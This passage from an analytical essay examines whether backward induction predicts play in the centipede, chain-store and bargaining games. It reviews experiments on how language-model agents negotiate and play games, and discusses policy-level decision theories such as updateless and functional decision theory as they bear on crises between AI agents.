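Skill at looking ahead doesn't remove this temptation. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) tested world-class chess players on the race to 100 and the centipede game. Many solved the race, but in the centipede game they behaved like students and almost never played the equilibrium. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that chess experts were more likely to play the equilibrium against each other than against students. The results conflict, and chess players may be less alike than the label suggests. But neither study gives much support to the idea that an agent able to reason backward will do so against every opponent.

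Aumann's 1995 theorem gives a set of beliefs that would be enough. In the four-move game, they build up as follows:

- B takes at move 4 if B is rational.
- A takes at move 3 if A is rational and knows that B is.
- B takes at move 2 if B is rational, knows that A is rational, and knows that A knows that B is.
- A takes at move 1 if A is rational and knows all of this about B.

In backward induction, each extra move requires another layer of knowledge about what the other players know. If rationality is common knowledge, there are enough layers for a game of any length. Aumann regarded common knowledge of rationality as an ideal condition that real players rarely meet.

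### What a surprising move means

The best-known objection concerns what B should think if A passes at move 1. Under the theorem's assumptions A never does this, but A takes because of what B would do after a pass, so A needs to know how B would react.

B might conclude from the pass that A is generous, or calculates badly, or thinks that B does. If B thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that A will pass again, B should pass too, because the chance of getting 32 outweighs the risk of getting 4 instead of 8. And if A can foresee that, A was right to pass. This is roughly Binmore's criticism. Philip Reny, another game theorist, showed that in games of this kind rationality can't remain common belief once the first player has passed.

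The philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden made a similar argument in 1989 about a prisoner's dilemma repeated for a known number of rounds. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Backward induction from the last round leads both to defect throughout. Pettit and Sugden allow that the players may begin with a shared belief in each other's rationality. But a player considering cooperating in the first round can't assume that this belief would survive if she cooperated. She therefore can't conclude that her opponent would defect in every later round whatever she did.

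Defenders of backward induction can reply that A's pass was a slip. In *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, Catonini and Penta (2022) take such reasoning to mean, in part, that players regard an unexpected move as an unintended mistake, so their predictions for the rest of the game depend only on what remains of it. Under forward induction, players instead look for a purpose behind the move.

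A surprising move is easier to explain as a mistake when it comes from a tired diplomat than when it comes from an agent known for calculating reliably. The better an agent is at looking ahead, the more reason its opponent has to think the move was deliberate. So the first premise, if true, makes the third harder to defend.

Looking for a purpose doesn't always lead B to pass, however. B might reason that A is rational and passed in the hope that B would pass too. If so, A plans to take 16 coins at move 3, and B should take 8 now. A can foresee this and takes at move 1, as backward induction predicts. Game theorists have generalised this argument to players who interpret each other's moves as rational for as long as they can. But *King of the Hill* (2016) lists Binmore, Reny and several others who are more critical, and mentions a model in which other plausible assumptions about belief let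 the players leave the backward-induction path. Better calculation alone won't settle the dispute, because it is about how people or machines would interpret a surprising move.

### How a slight doubt makes bluffing rational

Selten's original chain store faced challengers in 20 towns, one after another. The argument for two towns also holds for 20. Selten accepted the logic but said that in the store's position he would fight the early challengers anyway, and that he would be very surprised if this failed. He called the conflict the chain-store paradox. Kamiński lists it, along with the centipede game, among the cases that led to criticism of backward induction from the late 1970s onward.

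In a group of 1982 papers, the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a slight doubt about the store could make fighting rational. Suppose the store still earns 5 where nobody enters, 2 if it shares and 0 if it fights. A challenger gets 2 if it enters and the store shares, 0 if the store fights, and 1 if it stays out. It therefore stays out if it thinks a fight is more likely than not. The store almost certainly has these payoffs, but it may be a committed fighter, which fights every challenger regardless of its payoff.

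In an example with two towns, there is a 10 per cent chance that the store is a committed fighter. An ordinary store will share in the second town. If it also shares in the first, it reveals that it is ordinary, the second challenger enters, and the store earns 4 in total.

Now suppose that an ordinary store fights the first challenger one time in nine. These bluffs then happen 0.9 × 1/9 = 10 per cent of the time, as often as fights by committed stores. A second challenger who has seen a fight therefore sees a 50 per cent chance of another, and is indifferent between entering and staying out. If the second challenger stays out two times in three after a fight, an ordinary store that fights in the first town earns nothing there and expects 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 2 = 4 in the second. It would also earn 4 by sharing twice, so bluffing one time in nine is part of an equilibrium.

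The effect grows with the number of towns. With one town, the first challenger stays out if the chance of a committed fighter is above 1/2. This threshold halves with each added town, so it is 1/4 with two towns, just under one in a thousand with 10, and just under one in a million with 20.

With 20 towns and a one in a thousand chance that the store is a committed fighter, the first 11 challengers stay out. They are nearly sure that the store is ordinary, but even an ordinary store would be likely to fight to keep later challengers in doubt. A challenger finds it worth entering only in the last nine towns.

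Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson found a similar result for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other will answer cooperation with cooperation, both can cooperate until close to the end. The number of rounds in which either defects has an upper limit that depends on the size of that chance and the payoffs but not on the length of the game.

These players still reason backward. They work out what each possible opponent would do later and update their beliefs as they go, as Fearon's players do when they don't know each other's costs. Capable AI agents might fit that model well. But an agent with many disputes ahead of it might then fight over something trivial, where a model with full information would predict that it gives way. Leaving the one in a thousand chance out of the model would make its predictions wrong for most of the crisis.

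### Whether AI agents could remove the doubt

AI agents might be able to give each other evidence that governments can't. One agent could let another read its code, or run a copy of it through simulated crises. Two countries might even use copies of the same model.

Inspection would have to leave almost no doubt about how an agent would behave. In the 20-town game, if inspection left a one in a thousand chance that the agent was a committed fighter, 11 challengers would still be afraid to enter. Goldstein describes present AI systems as hard to interpret and unpredictable in unfamiliar situations, and a real crisis would probably be unfamiliar. The inspectors would also have to establish what the agent would do after moves that nobody expects to see. Aumann's theorem would also require each side to know that the other was satisfied with the inspection, to know that the other knew this, and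 so on for as many layers as the game requires.

Copies of the same AI agent have an advantage in fitting the models, since each knows that its opponent calculates as it does. They might also estimate the odds of victory in the same way, which would reduce a risk that Goldstein sees between AI systems and people. But knowing that an opponent is a copy doesn't guarantee that either will use backward induction. In the centipede game, A might expect its copy, B, to pass whenever A would pass in B's place. Passing then looks better to A than it does under backward induction, which treats B's later moves as fixed. To act on this reasoning, the copies would have to choose a shared policy instead of considering only which move is best at the current point.

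When AI agents deal with people, much depends on what the people expect of the AI. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 67, so nobody should pick a higher number. If nobody does, nobody should pick a number above 44, and so on down to zero. Like backward induction, this logic depends on how far each player trusts the others to reason, but it isn't backward induction, because the players choose at the same time.

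The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. The share who picked zero rose from 4.2 to 15.3 per cent. Of the 11 students who picked zero against the models, six said they expected the models to work out that zero was the answer, and four said they expected the models to cooperate. Every student played against people first, so practice may explain part of the change.

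Both models, which were early versions, picked 50. A student who picked zero would still have won, because the average would have been 33 and the target 22. People can therefore overestimate how well a machine reasons without losing anything. In a crisis, the same mistake could be harmful if one side made a demand that only an opponent that reasoned perfectly would accept.

In the bargaining experiment by Fu and colleagues, people offered less to GPT-5.4 than to other people. But they were no more willing to accept an unfair offer from the model than from a person, unless the model's earnings might go to another participant. So facing a machine moved people's offers toward the equilibrium but not their decisions about whether to refuse an offer, and in a crisis a refusal can mean war.

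Johnson and colleagues also had players trained in backward induction bargain with untrained players. Offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between the equilibrium of $1.25 and the usual $2.11. A machine that calculates perfectly may be in the same position as the trained players. It would calculate that $1.25 is the right offer to an opponent like itself, but it would have to offer more to people who might refuse.

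## The view that language-model agents do not carry the induction through

A language model's training data includes explanations of backward induction and of the games economists use to illustrate it. Sceptics argue that this helps less than it seems to, because the model can reproduce the answer that a player in the ultimatum game should accept any positive offer but can't work out the answer to an unfamiliar game, such as a real crisis.

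On this view, models rely on memory and stop reasoning too early when memory doesn't help. These two claims need separate tests, because a model that had memorised nothing could still look only one step ahead.

### GPT-4 and the extra turn

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play two versions of the ultimatum game on NegotiationArena, a platform they built for language models to bargain with each other.

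The classic version has two turns and 10 units to divide. The researchers set the offers themselves, from 0 to 10 units, and presented each one to GPT-4 twenty times. It accepted nearly every offer above zero, as a player who cares only about its own units should.

The other version has three turns. Player 1 proposes, Player 2 can answer with a different proposal, and Player 1 then accepts or refuses. The extra turn shifts the power to Player 2, who can ignore the opening proposal and make the final offer. By backward induction, Player 2 should ask for 9 units and Player 1 should accept the remaining 1. The researchers again supplied every possible offer, this time on turn two, and ran 20 trials of each. GPT-4 now refused lower offers more often.

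In both versions, the player who decides last chooses between some units and none. GPT-4 accepted unfair splits in the two-turn game, so a dislike of them doesn't explain the difference. In its written reasoning for that game, GPT-4 sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game, and Bianchi and colleagues think the model may have memorised the rule about accepting anything above zero.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether GPT-4 looks ahead. Player 1's choice on turn three is the last in the game, so GPT-4 had no later moves to consider. It failed at this last choice, which is where backward induction begins. The researchers controlled Player 2's offers, so the test could not show whether GPT-4 would have asked for 9 units as Player 2.

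GPT-4 also moved towards a middle price when it should not have. When it played a buyer who valued an object at about ten times what it had cost the seller, it countered the seller's opening price with a higher offer in 41 per cent of trials, compared with 11 per cent for an ordinary buyer.

Backward induction is a chain of best replies to an opponent's known action, and models of that period had trouble even with single replies. In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) gave 14 models multiple-choice questions about economic rationality, graded by difficulty from 1 to 13. GPT-4 Turbo did best, but did no better than random guessing from grade 9 upward, where the questions begin to ask for such replies.

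### Board games, plain and disguised

Newer models have mastered the easier games but not Connect Four. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested nine models on tic-tac-toe, Nim and Connect Four. The three strongest, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, played Nim perfectly and tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. But each lost all ten of its Connect Four games against a search program. The program judges a position by playing out random continuations, so it is strong but makes mistakes. The models lasted 10.3 moves on average, whereas a perfectly played game takes each side at least 20.

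Perfect play in Nim, where players take objects from piles, is weak evidence of looking ahead, because a short arithmetical rule gives the right move in any position. A player who knows the rule doesn't have to search the game tree, as in Bonanno's race to 100. Tic-tac-toe has few positions, and people have written about most of them. Connect Four has a much larger tree and no rule as simple as Nim's. So the models did well only where memory could replace search, as the sceptical view predicts.

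Rada and Lisý then tested the role of memory more directly, by disguising tic-tac-toe. In one version, the players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The nine numbers fit into a square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15, so this is tic-tac-toe without the board. A harder disguise adds 5 to every number, which makes the winning total 30. A model that only remembered positions on the usual board should play much worse. Rada and Lisý ran this test on the six smaller models, against a perfect opponent:

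| Model | Optimal moves, ordinary game | Optimal moves, harder disguise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The two models that were weakest at the ordinary game got worse. The other four played at least as well as before, which is evidence that they weren't relying on memory alone. Some models recognised the game from its rules and could have used what they remembered. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries for the harder disguise, and it still chose an optimal move 99 per cent of the time. A model may recognise a game without naming it, so Rada and Lisý don't claim to have separated memory from reasoning.

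The evidence for recall is stronger in games where both players move at once. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes models that solve every textbook game but do much worse when a program generates the payoffs.

The results of a later model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3 make the general claim about recall hard to defend. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based environments whose rules and goals the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote down each environment's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. However, these environments don't test whether the model can work out what a rival with different aims will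 do.

Losing at Connect Four also doesn't show that a model would fail in a crisis, because the two-period crisis has only a handful of decisions. In a real crisis, the harder part may be working out what the moves and payoffs are.

### An announced last round

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested whether models change their behaviour as the end of a game approaches. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each. They can keep the tokens or put them into a shared pot, and each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 on each token, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. In the last round, players who care only about their own tokens contribute nothing. Backward induction extends this to all ten rounds. In Teo's human comparison data, people contributed about 0.9 tokens less with each round.

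Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Average contributions rose slightly over the rounds at every size. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. But when the prompt identified the last round, it still contributed its usual amount at all but one setting for output randomness. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a level of cooperation that suits the type of game and then keep to it.

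Like GPT-4's refusals on turn three, this is a failure at the last step, where no lookahead is needed. It may also reflect a cooperative disposition, since the versions trained to follow instructions started with higher contributions than those without that training. The result may not extend to larger models, because the larger models in Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) did stop cooperating in the last round.

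Losing track of the rounds can help a bargainer. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) models a player who can't tell whether the final period has arrived. A player who knew it had arrived would accept any offer better than nothing, but one who thinks there may be more periods can credibly refuse a poor offer, so a proposer who understands this has to offer more. An AI agent that ignored the round number might also get better terms, but only if its opponent knew about this weakness. An opponent who didn't know would make the usual low final offer, and the agent would refuse it.

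### Chains of the wrong length

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) introduces games in which each extra step of reasoning leads to a different action, so a player's choice reveals how many steps the player took. In one game, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24. A player who ignores the other asks for 70. One who expects the other to ask for 70 asks for 68 to get 92, one who expects 68 asks for 66, and so on.

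The researchers told each model how many steps its opponent would take and checked whether the model took exactly one more. They tested up to ten steps in four games. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro were right between 71 and 93 per cent of the time, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right only 41 to 54 per cent of the time, but at least 91 per cent of its answers in every game were within one step of the correct one. It worked out best replies correctly, unlike GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, but usually stopped one step too early.

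Claude began to fall short after the fourth step. At about that point, the researchers began stating the opponent's level of sophistication as a number instead of describing it in words. Claude may therefore have misread the task and matched the stated level when it should have gone one higher. In that case, the shortfall would not show a limit on how far it can reason.

The players in these games choose simultaneously, so the chain consists of beliefs about the other player and not of later moves. In bargaining, a chain of the wrong length can be more harmful, because each added stage gives the last offer to the other player. The three-stage bargain over 100 points can be made shorter or longer with the same discount factors of 0.6 and 0.4:

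| Number of stages | First player's correct opening offer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 25.6 |

If the first player in the four-stage game reasons as if there were three stages, it offers 16 to an opponent who could get the equivalent of 25.6 by refusing. The opponent refuses, even though both players calculate each step correctly. If the first player instead treated the three-stage game as if it had four stages, it would offer 25.6 where 16 was enough. It would get fewer points but still reach a deal.

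The models in Zhang and Sarkar's study had much more trouble when they had to infer an opponent's depth of reasoning from 30 of its past choices. Accuracy stayed between 80 and 91 per cent in the game with requests from 50 to 70, but fell to between 10 and 18 per cent in an auction where losing bidders also pay, and below 3 per cent in a game where two players make competing demands. This result is the more worrying one for crisis bargaining, because governments also have to infer how many steps of reasoning an opponent will take.

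Models may also fail to use what they have inferred. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in games with hidden information. They trained simple statistical models to read a language model's estimates, such as its estimate of an opponent's strategy, from its internal activity. Choosing the best actions given those estimates would have raised payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. However, the prompt for the repeated games required the models to answer with only a single letter, so they could not work through the problem in writing, as an agent in a crisis probably could.

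### Bargaining for too long

Players who reason backward can see where further bargaining would lead, so in many bargaining models they settle almost at once. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested this prediction on language models in a supply-chain negotiation. A seller and a buyer have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to both sides.

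In equilibrium, a buyer who makes the first offer settles in round one. If the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. Across the cases in the experiment, agreement takes an average of 1.25 rounds.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In the main comparison, negotiations lasted 2.98 rounds on average. The models reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time, but after discounting for delay they kept only 66 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 96 per cent in equilibrium.

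More capable models were slower on average. The three companies' flagships took an average of 3.25 rounds, ranging from 2.68 for GPT-5.2 to 3.75 for Qwen3-Max, while the weakest models took 2.75. But before discounting, the flagships captured 98.9 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 91.0 per cent for the weakest models. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, which the flagships never did. In a crisis, the equivalent would be accepting a settlement worse than war.

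The models did respond to losses from delay, taking 3.39 rounds when each side lost 10 per cent per round and 2.63 when the buyer lost 60 per cent. Slow bargaining may also be consistent with looking ahead. The equilibrium assumes that both sides play it, and if the other side might not, there is a reason to try several offers.

Delay could still be dangerous where talks carry a risk of war. If each round carried the 4 per cent risk from the brinkmanship example, the total risk would be about 5 per cent over 1.25 rounds and 11 per cent over 2.98. Agents might settle sooner if they faced such a risk, as they did when delay became more expensive.

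### Giving the calculation to a solver

An agent can call a solver, a program that computes the answer, instead of doing backward induction in its own text. Rada and Lisý describe earlier work in which a language model writes code to represent a game and a planning algorithm then chooses the moves. Training may also help. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a small model trained on single moves of a board game made optimal moves 77 per cent of the time in full games.

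This is a good answer to the claim that language-model agents can't calculate far enough ahead. But a person or the model still has to describe the game to the solver. If the description of the two-period crisis left out the second period, the solver would return the short-sighted answer without making an error.

A solver also can't predict whether an agent's opponents will accept the equilibrium offer. Several agents in GLEE, the 2026 competition that Srivastava and Aglan entered, faced this problem.

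Srivastava and Aglan's rule-based agent, which scored so badly in replays when it used the equilibrium rules alone, caps each of its demands at between 52 and 80 per cent of the pot. In setting the cap, it treats any backward-induction share above 70 per cent as 70 per cent. Because the cap never falls below 52 per cent, the agent can ask for half even when the opponent will have the last word and backward induction gives the agent less than 40 per cent. A policy of proposing and accepting even splits also did badly. It lost 443 to 603 points in replays where the logs determined every opponent move.

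Srivastava and Aglan also estimated the smallest share of the pot that AI opponents would accept. In one setting, where their own agent lost 5 per cent of its payoff each round, this minimum was about 51 per cent for opponents that lost nothing by waiting and about 28 per cent for those that lost 20 per cent per round. The standard formula for bargaining without a deadline gives 100 and 17 per cent. More patient opponents therefore demanded more, as theory predicts, but the difference was much smaller than the formula implies.

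*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent in which a solver chooses the numbers and a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, writes the messages. When the deadline is known, the solver reasons back from it. But with patient players, the solver's answer swings between high and low depending on whether the number of rounds is odd or even, so Arnold blends it with the answer for a game without a deadline and uses exact backward induction only near the end. In games with no deadline, the agent keeps its share between 30 and 70 per cent, because the formula can otherwise produce a demand for everything or nothing. In bargaining simulations, the agent scored highest against an opponent programmed to play rationally and barely above zero against one that never conceded.

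*How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) describes a third entry, which uses theory only as a constraint and chooses its moves based on running estimates of how opponents respond.

An agent can soften the equilibrium demand in this way and still use backward induction. In the one-period crisis where war is worth 25 to B, A's equilibrium demand is 75. If A has learned that opponents like B fight if offered less than 40, it should demand 60, and it still reaches that figure by reasoning back from B's reply. A crisis model could describe such an agent, but only with good information about what its opponents refuse. Srivastava and Aglan's main agent could gather that information from the 117,280 games it played. Governments have no comparable record of crises between AI agents.

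### The two-period crisis with a short-sighted side

If an agent looks only one period ahead, a crisis can end more peacefully than the models predict. In the two-period example, where A's chance of winning a war falls from 0.8 to 0.2, an A that considers only the current period accepts 70 and then 10 instead of attacking at the start.

| How far A looks ahead | Outcome | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
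| Both periods | War in the first period | 150 | 25 |
| Current period only | Peace | 80 | 120 |

Peace saves the 25 that war would have destroyed, but A ends up 70 worse off and B gains 95.

Short-sightedness in B has the opposite effect. B could prevent the war by limiting its own rise, but if it considered only the current period, it would see no reason to do so. It would offer 70, and an A that looked ahead would attack.

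An agent that relied on recall could make a different mistake. Books about war often describe declining powers that attacked while they still could, and a model might follow that pattern wherever it recognised a rising rival. Suppose that A's chance of winning falls only from 0.8 to 0.7. War in the second period is then worth 60 to A, so B will offer 60. If B offers 95 in the first period, A gets 155 from peace and 150 from war. A would do better to accept, but it would fight if it followed the familiar pattern. Relying on recall may therefore make war more likely, whereas looking too short a distance ahead makes it less likely, because A accepts deals that a better reasoner would reject.

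A peace that depends on A's agent being short-sighted may not last through many crises, because A's government loses 70 by using such an agent. The government could avoid the loss by giving the agent a solver and a description of both periods, and the agent would then attack.

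## The view that ideal agents would choose whole policies

In the two-period crisis, two sides that reason backward correctly go to war, although both would do better if A could trust B to share more in the second period. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that an ideal agent would use policy-level reasoning instead of choosing move by move. It would choose the plan that is best as a whole and then follow it, even if a step looks worse than the alternatives when the time comes to take it. Such an agent could do backward induction as well as any solver, but would not apply it to its own later choices.

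### Nuclear retaliation and the toxin puzzle

Much of the philosophical argument began with nuclear deterrence. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation, N, that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its rival would probably discover a bluff through spies or leaks, so N has to actually intend to retaliate. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. N knows that it would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

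Kavka argued that N ought to form the intention to retaliate, because it will very probably prevent the attack and N will then never have to act on it. But he also argued that N cannot form this intention while remaining rational and moral. An intention to do something has to rest on reasons for doing it, and all of N's reasons are for having the intention. N could pledge to retaliate, but it would still know that it should break the pledge if the attack came.

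N's reasons for holding back are moral, whereas the players in crisis models care only about their payoffs. Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) involves neither morality nor war. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention, and if she passes, the money reaches her account by ten in the morning. She is then free to change her mind.

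In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a woman is offered a million dollars if a brain scanner shows at midnight that she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day, which she would gladly accept for the money. But by the afternoon she either has the money or doesn't, and drinking can't affect that. If she sees this at midnight, she expects not to drink, so she doesn't intend to, and the scanner will show it. The contract rules out using a hypnotist or hiring a hitman to kill her if she fails to drink. Kavka concluded that people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like.

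She has reasoned by backward induction about her own actions, starting with her best action at the last step and working back to the midnight scan. Each step is correct, but she fails the scan, which costs her a million dollars.

### Gauthier and McClennen on keeping to a plan

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that N could rationally retaliate. According to the summary in *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991), Gauthier started from cases where an agent does best by intending an action but not by performing it. He held that it is rational to form the intention in these cases, and that if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to carry it out. Kavka had reasoned in the other direction, concluding that the agent cannot form the intention because the act would be irrational.

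Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defends drinking the toxin with a comparison. Suppose the person could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of her intention, a million dollars would be well worth a miserable night. Simply deciding to drink would earn her the same money without the night on the couch, so Gauthier thinks this must be rational too.

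Another philosopher, Edward McClennen, named the two ways of planning in his 1990 book, *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, predicting what it will prefer at each later step and considering only plans it will be willing to finish. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it because it is the plan. The resolute chooser gets the million dollars and drinks the toxin, while the sophisticated chooser stays healthy but gets no money.

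For Gauthier and McClennen, being rational means following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, even if it sometimes leads to an action that doesn't serve them. Many philosophers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) reports no widespread agreement that drinking the toxin is rational, and some readers see the theory's conclusion that it is rational as a reason to reject the theory.

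### Choosing before knowing the situation

Contributors to the online forum LessWrong turned a similar idea into a theory of how a program should decide. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, considers an AI that can access its own source code and must choose an output for the input it has received. The AI considers every place where its code or equivalent code runs, including simulations of it on other people's computers, and works out how each possible output would change events there.

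Dai at first expected that choosing the best output for each input would also produce the best overall strategy. In a later post, which *UDT1.01* quotes, he reported an apparent counterexample. The corrected theory therefore compares whole policies. A policy f assigns an action to every input that the agent might receive. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes its expected utility as

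EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every possible history E.

U(E) is how much the agent values the history E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows the policy f. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility before it looks at any input. When an input arrives, the agent looks up the action that this policy assigns to that input.

An updateless agent chooses a whole policy by ranking policies only once, using its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything. It still reacts to what it observes, because a policy can assign different actions to different inputs.

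This changes the result of Osborne's entry game, where backward induction rules out the incumbent's plan to fight. An updateless incumbent evaluates the plan only from the start of the game. If challengers can predict what it will do, its payoff is 2 if it plans to fight and 1 if it plans to acquiesce.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. In Dai's version, the agent begins with $100, and a perfect predictor would produce these results:

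| Policy | Money after heads | Money after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after heads | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse after heads | $100 | $100 | $100 |

If the coin lands heads, the agent knows that it has missed its chance of the $10,000 and that paying will cost it $100. An agent that chooses move by move refuses, while an updateless agent pays because the policy of paying is better by $4,950 on average. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents following the two most common decision theories would refuse, even though they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss.

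Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega is correct with probability q whichever policy the agent has, paying is better when 5,000 × (2q − 1) is more than 50. This means q must be above 50.5 per cent, only slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold is this low because the prize is a hundred times the payment, and the ratio is rarely so favourable in a crisis.

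### Why predictability matters

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reach similar conclusions by treating a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. Two calculators will both give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, although neither affects the other. In the same way, an accurate prediction of an agent will match what the agent does. The agent should therefore ask which output of its decision function would have the best results, including the effects on everyone who has modelled that function.

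One example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a psychological twin. Each gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent that considers only what its own act can cause will defect, because defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. Its twin reasons identically, so each gets $1,000. An agent using functional decision theory expects its twin to reach the same conclusion, so it cooperates and each gets $1 million.

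A correlation between an act and a bad outcome is not enough reason to avoid the act. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an imaginary world where an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers die of cancer more often, but the lesion doesn't depend on any prediction of what a person will decide, so someone in that world who enjoys smoking should smoke.

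An opponent in a crisis could resemble either the twin or the lesion. If A has run copies of B's agent through simulated crises, A's demand depends on B's policy, and B can get a more favorable demand by having a better policy. If A's demand comes from standing orders written without considering how B decides, no policy of B's will change it.

Backward induction starts from the last move, and in the centipede game an agent with a predictable policy can do better by departing from it even there. At move 4, B can take 32 coins or pass and get 16. Suppose A can predict B perfectly and responds in its own interest. If B would take at move 4, A takes at move 3 and B gets 4. If B would take at move 2, A takes at move 1 and B gets 1. If B would always pass, A passes too, and the game ends with 64 for A and 16 for B. B's best policy is therefore to pass at move 4, even though taking would give it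 16 more coins at that point.

Both theories are unfinished. Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that judges what would follow from each possible output, but says that nobody knows how to build one in general. Schwarz (2018) objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that an agent using the theory must suppose that a fixed function returns something other than its actual output. That is like asking what would happen if the two calculators were right and the sum were 7,337.

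### Refusing a low offer

In the one-period crisis, war is worth 50 to A and 25 to B, and A makes a single demand. If both reason by backward induction, A demands 75 and B accepts the remaining 25. Suppose instead that B's policy is to refuse any share below 40.

| B's policy | What A expects | Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept anything at least as good as war | B will accept 25 | Peace | 75 | 25 |
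| Refuse less than 40 | B will refuse less than 40 | Peace | 60 | 40 |
| Refuse less than 40 | B will accept 25 | War | 50 | 25 |

If A foresees B's policy, it demands 60, because 60 is better than the 50 it would get by fighting, and B gains 15. If A doesn't foresee it, A demands 75 and the two sides fight. B gets 25 whether it fights or accepts the demand, so A bears the whole loss of 25.

The policy is riskier for B against a cautious opponent. Suppose an A that failed to foresee B's policy would demand only 65. B could accept and get 35, but under the policy it fights and gets 25. B therefore risks losing 10 for a chance to gain 5, so the policy benefits B on average only if the chance that A foresees it is above two in three.

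War is impossible in this game if both sides reason backward and know each other's payoffs. It becomes possible when B chooses a policy and A misjudges it. The risk of war falls if A predicts B's policy more accurately, or if B takes steps to make its policy known before A decides.

The theory gives no reason for B to set its minimum at 40 in particular. That figure matches B's 40 per cent chance of winning a war, which might make it seem fair, but B could instead refuse anything below 49 and A would still rather concede than fight. A could also adopt a policy, and if the two policies demanded more than 100 in total, the result would be war.

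### Keeping a promise to a weaker rival

In the two-period crisis, B's power is growing, and B benefits from a generous policy. A would get 150 by attacking in the first period. If B gives A all 100 in the first period and reliably gives it at least 50 in the second, A gets at least 150 from peace and has no reason to attack. B keeps up to 50, compared with 25 after a war.

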